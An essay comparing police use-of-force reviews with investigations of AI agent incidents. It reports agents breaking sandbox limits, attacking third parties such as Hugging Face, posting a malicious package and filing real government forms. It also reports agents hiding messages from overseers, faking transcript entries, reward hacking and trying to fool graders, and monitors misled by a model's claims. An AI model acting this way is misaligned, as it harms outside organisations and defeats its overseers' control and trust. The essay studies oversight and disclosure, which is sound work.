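# Investigating harmful actions by AI systems: lessons from police use-of-force review

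## How police review uses of force, and what an AI investigation must find out

An AI incident investigation examines an event in which an AI system's action caused harm or unauthorised access, or nearly did. Most of these events involve agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after being told repeatedly to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens its account of agent failures with that case.

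Investigators have to establish what happened, who or what did it, why, whether a rule was broken, and what should change. Answering one of these questions may not answer another. An agent might follow every written rule and still wipe a database, because nobody had thought to remove its ability to delete things. Or it might ignore a plain instruction and do no lasting damage, because a backup existed.

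People disagree about who should investigate. The developer, the company that builds the model, knows the system best but also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may know more about what the agent was supposed to be doing. Some people want outsiders to investigate at the developer's invitation, while others want a public body with legal powers. Others care less about who investigates than about making sure the investigation doesn't assign blame.

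American police departments have argued over the same choices for decades, because they too hold much of the evidence about harm their own people do. A use-of-force review is the inquiry that a police force or an outside body makes after an officer uses force. Two recent guides describe how to conduct one. The Police Executive Research Forum, a membership organisation of police chiefs and sheriffs, published *Managing Officer-Involved Critical Incidents* (2025), which includes a survey that 148 agencies answered. Kollar (2026), in *Best Practices for Investigating an Officer-Involved Critical Incident*, describes the methods of Ohio's state Bureau of Criminal Investigation, where he is assistant superintendent and has investigated or supervised more than 380 cases. Both guides come from inside the profession and describe good practice, which an ordinary department may not match.

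### A police shooting review, step by step

Investigators must first preserve the evidence, because they can usually correct a report weeks later but can't recover what rain has washed away from a shooting scene. Kollar has them call ahead on the way to check that medical help is coming, that officers have closed off the scene and that someone is logging everyone who enters. The perimeter should be larger than seems necessary, and anyone without a task inside it should leave, including the chief. Investigators also need a warrant or the owner's consent to search. If a paramedic has already moved an object, they should leave it where it is and record that it was moved.

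Officers and witnesses then wait apart from one another, because people who discuss a shooting contaminate each other's memories. Kollar describes an extreme case in which a driver hit an officer with his car, the officer shot him dead, and the car careened into a strip-mall car park. A young woman who worked there told reporters that the driver had run away on foot and that an ambulance had taken his passenger. In fact, the driver was still behind the wheel, and there had been no passenger. She knew nobody involved and had no reason to lie. She had put the story together from what she saw and what other people told her.

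Investigators gather recordings from cameras worn on officers' uniforms, dashboard cameras, doorbells, shops and bystanders' phones. They photograph the officer from all four sides, count the cartridges left in the gun and measure where everything lies. Bullet paths and bloodstains can support or contradict a witness who says the person shot was on the ground when the officer fired. Investigators also note the light, including which street lamps were working, because a camera doesn't register a dark street as an eye does. The case may depend on whether an officer could reasonably have mistaken a phone for a gun. If someone has died, a forensic pathologist performs an autopsy and will normally classify the death as a homicide, which means only that another person caused it, while whether it was a crime is a legal question.

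The officer's own statement causes the most trouble, partly for legal reasons. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets had to answer questions or lose their jobs, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the answers against them. An employer can therefore order an officer to explain a shooting, but the explanation must never reach the criminal investigators. Police call this separation a wall, and information may pass through it only from the criminal side to the internal side. In Philadelphia, an officer must give internal investigators a statement within 72 hours, behind such a wall. If prosecutors bring charges after an officer has been ordered to give a statement, they may have to show that none of their evidence came from it.

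Officers' memory is the other difficulty. They nearly always underestimate how many shots they fired, and Kollar warns that an investigator who keeps repeating a question may get a guess, which the officer will later recall as fact. For the same reason, the Police Executive Research Forum now recommends that officers describe what they perceived before they watch any footage and add clarifications afterwards, a change from its 2014 advice to let them watch first.

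The criminal inquiry asks whether the officer broke the law. In the Forum's survey, 87 per cent of agencies either stayed out of this inquiry or took part with another agency in the lead. Detectives in an ordinary murder case mostly want to know who did it, but in a police shooting that is usually known, and the decisive issue is why the officer fired. Investigators collect the facts and a prosecutor decides on charges, though arrangements vary a good deal. In Mesa, Arizona, according to the Mesa Police Department's *Critical Incident Review*, the city's own homicide detectives gather the evidence, but the county attorney sends a lawyer to the scene and makes the final decision.

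A separate administrative inquiry, usually run by the force's internal affairs unit, which investigates its own officers, examines whether the officer broke department policy. The standard of proof is typically "more likely than not", which is lower than in a criminal court. Investigators also look at more of what happened before and after the use of force, including whether the officer made the situation worse while approaching, whether a less lethal weapon would have been enough, and whether anyone called for medical help in time. Some 47 per cent of the surveyed agencies delay this inquiry until the criminal one ends, while 30 per cent run the two together and the rest decide case by case. One agency explained that waiting "gives us cover". The Forum firmly and reasonably rejects that justification, because a prosecutor's decision not to charge is very weak evidence that the officer followed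 training.

An officer can follow the law and department policy and still kill someone whom better equipment or a different plan would have saved. The Police Executive Research Forum therefore wants the agency assessed after every case, starting with a tactical debrief within 72 hours to identify urgent problems. A review board then considers longer-term changes. Mesa's board of three civilians and five department members reviews decision-making, tactics, force and supervision, and sends recommendations to the chief. Baltimore set up its board to judge officers, but the city's deputy police commissioner, Brian Nadeau, says it often found fault with training and supervision instead.

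The last step is publication, on which state laws differ widely. The Forum advises departments to decide in advance when they will release footage and the officer's name, and to withhold the name only where the law or a credible threat requires it. Releasing only some of the footage also carries a risk. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, complains in a foreword to Kollar's manual that the first body-camera clip tends to settle public opinion before investigators have found footage from other angles.

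### The reasonable officer

The main legal test for police use of force comes from Graham v. Connor, a 1989 Supreme Court case. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice. He saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's pleas to get him sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries. Connor then learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

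Under *Graham v. Connor* (reproduced by FindLaw), courts must judge force "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. The force must have been objectively reasonable given the facts the officer faced. Kollar lists the considerations courts start from: how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was actively resisting, and whether he posed an immediate threat to anyone. The officer's motive, good or bad, does not affect whether the force was lawful. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to apply this test, without deciding whether Connor and his colleagues had gone too far. *Graham* was a civil suit for damages. Criminal charges mostly depend on state statutes, though reasonableness matters there too.

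A reviewer must decide how far back to look. On a highway outside Houston in 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car, killing him. The first shot came two seconds after Felix jumped. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life, and they ruled for him. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. It held that the inquiry into force "has no time limit", so the reason for the stop and everything the two men did before the shooting may count. The justices did not decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself, here by jumping onto the car.

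Some of this applies fairly well to AI. The single command that did the damage corresponds to Felix's two seconds, and the instructions, permissions and earlier errors that led to it may have come hundreds of steps earlier. The warning about hindsight also applies. An agent that deletes a live database because its instructions wrongly labelled it a test copy has failed differently from one that deletes it despite an order to leave it alone. Investigators may find it easier to establish what information an agent had than what an officer saw in the dark.

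But nobody has a settled idea of what a "reasonable agent" would do, because there is no body of trained, experienced agents whose habits could set the standard. A court can put motive aside because it is judging one act, but someone investigating an AI's action to prevent a repeat has to consider motive. The same model will face similar situations again, and whatever produced the action is still in it.

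### AI counterparts

Investigators of an AI case rely mainly on two kinds of record. The transcript records one agent's run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls (requests to other software) and outputs. The chain of thought is the part of the transcript that contains the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. The table compares these and other parts of an AI investigation with their police equivalents.

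| Police shooting | AI incident | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer | Agent | An agent has no job to lose and no right to silence |
| Police department | Developer | A deployer may have chosen the task and the permissions |
| Securing the scene | Saving logs, settings and the exact model version | The "scene" may span several companies' computers |
| Camera footage | Transcript | It also holds what the agent read, but only if the software stored it |
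| Physical evidence | Altered files and access logs | The victim may hold these |
| Officer's statement | Chain of thought | The model writes it before acting, not afterwards |
| Criminal inquiry | Inquiry by a prosecutor or regulator | The target is a person or a company |
| Internal affairs | Developer's own investigators | They may have helped to build or test the system |
| Review board | Outside reviewers | No standard membership or powers |
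| Publication | Incident report | The developer often writes it |

The comparison between chain of thought and the officer's statement is probably the most likely to mislead. An officer speaks to investigators after the event, often with a lawyer's advice, whereas a model produces its reasoning text during the run. Fading memory is therefore not a problem, but it is hard to tell whether the text reflects what drove the action. Asking a model afterwards why it did something is closer to the police interview, and Kollar's worry about repeated questions seems to apply there, because the questioning may produce the answer.

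The *Garrity* wall also has no obvious equivalent in AI investigations. Kollar points out that the rule covers only government employees and contractors. It does not apply when a private AI company orders its engineers to explain a failure. The engineers still have their ordinary right not to incriminate themselves when police question them.

### Reruns, copies and control of the evidence

Investigators can rerun an AI model in the recorded situation, or an altered one, to see whether it repeats the behaviour. Police reviewers can't do this, because no one can restage a shooting with the same officer in the same state of mind. In the Replit case, investigators could remove one sentence from the agent's instructions and count how often it still deletes the database. A single rerun settles little because a model's output varies from run to run, so they might need a few hundred. Rerunning works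 only if someone has kept the right model version and can rebuild the surroundings, including the other software the agent was using.

AI investigations also differ from police reviews in scale. A developer can have thousands of copies of a model at work at once, all with the same flaw, so by the time investigators read the first transcript, the same thing may have happened elsewhere. This makes the early debrief more urgent than it is for police, and it makes it harder to define a single incident. Withdrawing a model during the investigation can also be more disruptive than taking one officer off patrol, because it may interrupt the work of everyone who uses the model.

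Police departments once controlled nearly all the evidence about a use of force, and Chuck Wexler, executive director of the Police Executive Research Forum, thinks this contributed to some of the public's present cynicism. Phones and doorbell cameras ended that control. An AI developer today is often in a position closer to that of a police department forty years ago. It may own the model, the transcripts and the equipment needed to rerun the incident, and a bystander has nothing to film. A deployer may keep its own logs, and a company whose systems an agent has entered can examine its own machines, but those records mostly show what the agent did and much less about why.

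### How many incidents there are

The Agent Incident Registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues compiled it by searching 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merging duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. In 336 of the records, a generative system (one that produces text, code or other content, unlike a self-driving car) took the action itself. Of those, 81 involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm, but a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data does not, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

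The figure of 81 out of 336, or 24 per cent, is the share of registry records that involved realised harm, not the chance that an agent will cause harm. Estimating that chance would require the number of agent runs or of agents in use, which the registry lacks. The registry contains what people chose to publish, and security researchers publish many demonstrations. Across the full catalogue, realised harm occurred in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or flaws reported to vendors, but in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker. The 24 per cent mostly reflects the mix of these two kinds of record. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources from the 336, the share rose to 40 per cent, although no agent had become more dangerous. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced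 what they collected and how they labelled it.

Police figures are also poor, but the number of officers is known, so a rate can be calculated. The Police Executive Research Forum cites 1,164 fatal police shootings in the United States in 2023 and 758,707 officers, or roughly one for every 650 officers. The shooting count comes from the *Washington Post* because reporting to the FBI is voluntary and only about 60 per cent of agencies took part in 2024.

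The registry's blank fields may matter more to an investigator than its totals. In 390 of the 487 records, the public sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked or failed. None of the records shows how much access the agent had to its tools.

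## The case for investigation by the developer itself

The simplest reason to let the developer investigate is that its logs contain much of what public registries lack, such as which safeguards failed and which tools the agent could reach. Its staff also know which odd-looking log entries are routine, and they can stop a model and change how the next one is trained without asking anyone's permission. Some of the evidence is dangerous to share. The transcript of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it, possibly through a flaw that nobody has patched, and may contain the victim's passwords. A company may also be more willing to investigate if it expects to keep control of what it finds.

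Police chiefs defend internal affairs on similar grounds. Internal investigators know the department's tactics and policies, and they can order an officer to answer questions. The chief can take the officer off patrol the same night and change the training for everyone else. Chiefs also argue that if the public holds them responsible for discipline, they need control of the inquiry that leads to it. But few chiefs extend this argument to criminal investigations, and most agencies let someone else lead those. Police shootings therefore usually get an outside inquiry as well as an internal one, whereas a developer's investigation of its own AI system may be the only one.

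### OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to find a weakness in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access, and escaped through Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

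Hugging Face noticed the security incident first and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, but it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders first found Hugging Face credentials on July 20, among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI went public the next day.

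OpenAI had preserved the storage of a compromised Artifactory server and the files from the outside account. It also reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and test runs to find when the behaviour began. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and suggest changes, working as an expert for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often choose that arrangement because it can keep an expert's work confidential. OpenAI doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked.

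Some of the causes were in the test itself. No model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to succeed, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents with more room to reason could also become more likely to join in.

The findings about training are more revealing. These models learn by trial and error, earning a reward when a grader accepts their work. Sometimes they earn it in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, submitted an exact copy and got the reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs for the models involved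 in the attack. In a run that helped to produce the research model, agents also probed their surroundings more as training went on, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging between them rose sharply.

By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It is moving risky code into virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and tests, and training models against the behaviours it found. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is evaluating its own monitoring on the incident that prompted the improvements.

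### The warnings before the attack

The same report contains the most damaging evidence against OpenAI's handling of the incident. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI then had at least three chances to notice that something was wrong.

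| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the internal network | An alert about the scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
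| July 4–5 | Used Artifactory so heavily that it went down | An alert, then an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands | Took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |

The June decision is the hardest to defend. Responders had correctly worked out that agents were using a package store to communicate with each other and to reach other parts of the network, and the break-in at Hugging Face would not happen for another two weeks. Perhaps they thought this was what a hacking test ought to look like. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

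The responders did more in July. They rebuilt the server, removed the password that agents had shared and blocked the flaws they knew about. On July 6 OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But the responders had dealt only with a compromised server and had not addressed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they started a new message board, this time hiding their notes in folder names.

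OpenAI did have a written procedure for responding to incidents, which is covered in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan lets automated monitors, employees or users flag an incident, and a team then assesses the root cause and contains the damage. The August report does not make clear whether anyone invoked the plan in May or June. OpenAI is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, with set triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who may order a pause.

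### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. In all three, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

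In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems ran it. The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

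Anthropic's first explanation was fairly favourable to itself. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developer intends), because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, in an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's incident one piece at a time, and they had judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic now attributes its models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked,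 which the July account did not mention.

An outsider without a copy of Mythos 5 could not have run that experiment, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that made its model look worse. But by then the milder version had been circulating for six weeks, much like the first body-camera clip that Ohio's attorney general complains about.

The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. The first search had missed it. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed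 those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so a method like this is unavoidable. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. The large scan did detect that incident, but it is harder to know whether it would detect a subtler case of the same kind.

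The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a further case. It reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, examined an incident that the institute had already made public.

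### Visa applications and a false tip to the police

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on October 9 and described milder behaviour in four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

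News reports supplied some of the missing details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude agents filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the applications were incomplete, and the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. Another model sent a made-up homicide tip through the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved cases. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the contact fields blank.

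Anthropic found these cases by reviewing transcripts and told officials in early October. The visa applications were still unprocessed when reviewers found them, so the State Department had apparently not acted on them. Neither report mentions the Philadelphia police noticing the tip.

The dates weaken the claim that a developer can fix a problem at once. Nineteen of the 20 applications came in August, after Anthropic had halted its cyber tests and published its July findings. Its response had covered the kind of test where it found the first incidents, but agents doing other work could still access live websites. Anthropic has since restricted some of that access.

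### What only the developers could find, and what they left out

These inquiries support the main factual claim behind self-investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI could have traced the agents' cheating through the company's training runs. The organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models in their systems would not have asked for an investigation. The companies also reported facts that embarrass them, including a missed incident and a bad decision by on-call staff. Readers would probably not know about either otherwise.

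But having the records didn't mean anyone was looking at them. Anthropic searched its old transcripts because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the fourth incident because METR needed the files. OpenAI's own alert led it to the Hugging Face break-in, but a week late, and it confirmed the link only by comparing its findings with the victim's.

Most of what OpenAI left out concerns its own staff. It doesn't explain what the internal team did after seeing forbidden internet access in May, or how the on-call staff reached their decision in June. OpenAI says its review of how it responds to such incidents is separate and still under way. A police force would face obvious complaints if it published a full account of an officer's training and equipment but postponed the part about the supervisor.

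Some technical evidence is also missing. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published neither the prompt it gave the agents nor any code. It also left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter but included code. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to try anything that worked. OpenAI may have good security reasons to withhold some of the code, but they apply less obviously to the prompt.

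The omissions matter more because OpenAI's explanation is open to dispute. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's answers, but METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. The number of incidents is uncertain too. CBS News reported that OpenAI had found three more within days of its first disclosure. The August report mentions other outside services that the agents reached, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these were involved in the same three incidents.

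Anthropic also redacted an entire incident from its risk report, a regular publication about the dangers its models pose, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. The redaction may be justified, but readers cannot check this independently.

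### Procedures since the summer

Both companies have since changed how they catch and handle incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a live classifier that blocks dangerous actions and alerts a person, along with regular scans of transcripts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gives early guidelines for the safety documentation OpenAI thinks companies should be required to have before they continue training a frontier model. One of its three parts covers investigating misalignment incidents.

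OpenAI described its fuller system on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has a section on incident response and disclosure. The company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Training runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had again gained limited internet access. The summer's repairs had not fully contained its models, though the company did stop work this time.

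A 35-second stop might have helped on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's cloud systems. But such a stop would have made little difference on June 27, when the staff on call knew roughly what the agents were doing and advised letting the test run. Another of OpenAI's new rules is more relevant to that problem. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

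## The case for outside investigators invited by the developer

A company's account of its own failure is easier to believe when someone else has seen the evidence. A developer can let outsiders in without waiting for a law to require it. METR, which has now worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for this approach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its account of the Hugging Face attack. Companies can refuse to share their evidence, so investigators get access only if companies feel safe granting it. If the first company to cooperate regrets it, others may refuse. METR therefore accepts limits on what it may examine and publish, and tells readers what those limits were.

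An outside agency that investigates a police shooting can seek a warrant when someone withholds evidence. METR can only ask again.

Inviting investigators has the advantage of speed. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, 2026, and agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research on July 29. The investigators started work at OpenAI that evening and published on August 26, the day OpenAI released its own report. A public body could have moved that fast only if it already existed and had suitable staff ready.

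### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR as a contractor. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

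The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resemble questions METR had already proposed publicly for investigations of this kind. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement covered none of these three.

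OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, which they pieced together into roughly 6,000 files, leaving roughly 63,000 other messages. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

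The three investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. They could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They needed OpenAI's help throughout. The company switched off the filters that had stopped Sol from handling material about hacking, and it raised the team's usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

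Sol also took part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. The rest were copies of the unreleased research model, which the investigators could not question at all. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is an understandable safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the main model in an altered situation. For example, they could read that an agent had joined the attack after finding the message board, but couldn't test what the same model would have done without one.

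### A check that did not exist

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. Late on July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the bug it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. It created a folder in Artifactory whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

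An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving hidden text called a flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated flags and could produce the correct one for any task. They held back because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, and according to METR, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags.

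Instead, the agents spent the following days trying to defeat a scorer that didn't exist. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to swap them in. Others worked on faking the record of their own actions or tampering with the scoring. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit those near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Several went ahead, reasoning that it would benefit the group.

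The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

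To find out why, the investigators had Sol sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR bases its disagreement with OpenAI over motive on these results. The investigators had no time to check Sol's sorting in detail, and most agents had both motives, so the two accounts are closer than they appear. The difference still matters for prevention, because a developer that thinks its agents were after the answers may just hide the answers better. That would do little about agents that already have the answer and are trying to disguise how they got it.

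The investigators also reported what was in OpenAI's prompt, which the company had not published. It told agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The investigators found no agent that had decided the attack on Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Many wrote that it was out of bounds, and one of them carried on, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a third agent told it this would be social engineering. In the whole set of transcripts, Sol found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

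Like OpenAI, METR partly blames impossible tasks. It cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents on the board also gave one another orders. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to cooperate in some settings, which might explain why they obeyed, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to pursue this.

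### How the findings changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If it had stopped there, the published report would have been far thinner.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
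| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The complete message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On August 3 the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. They also offered to continue with what they had, provided they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take too long.

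During the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the board's name. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and linked 99 of them to an agent in the new transcripts, though in a few cases they couldn't find the exact step that produced the message.

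Once the investigators knew who had written and read each message, they could follow a project from the first order to its result. They also corrected their reading of "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board. They had taken it for a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name. They also found that their earlier scan for deception had missed all the faked transcript entries.

OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a result that made its own first selection look inadequate, and for then supplying the missing data. But while the investigators could estimate how much data they were missing, they had no way to get it if OpenAI had refused.

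### What the agreement left out

The outside investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their further break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, and any attacks on other organisations that were unrelated to reaching Hugging Face. The period it covered included June 26 and 27, when on-call staff advised that the test need not stop, but all seven questions were about the agents and the test. The investigation therefore did not help explain that decision, and the lack of an explanation is the most serious gap in OpenAI's own account.

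At the investigators' request, OpenAI shared one transcript from June, in which an agent gained administrator control of Artifactory. The agent also came across a message board that was already in use. The inquiry did not cover how the agents first learned to communicate this way.

The two reports published on August 26 also confirm each other less than readers might assume from their shared date. OpenAI used the outside investigation to write its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

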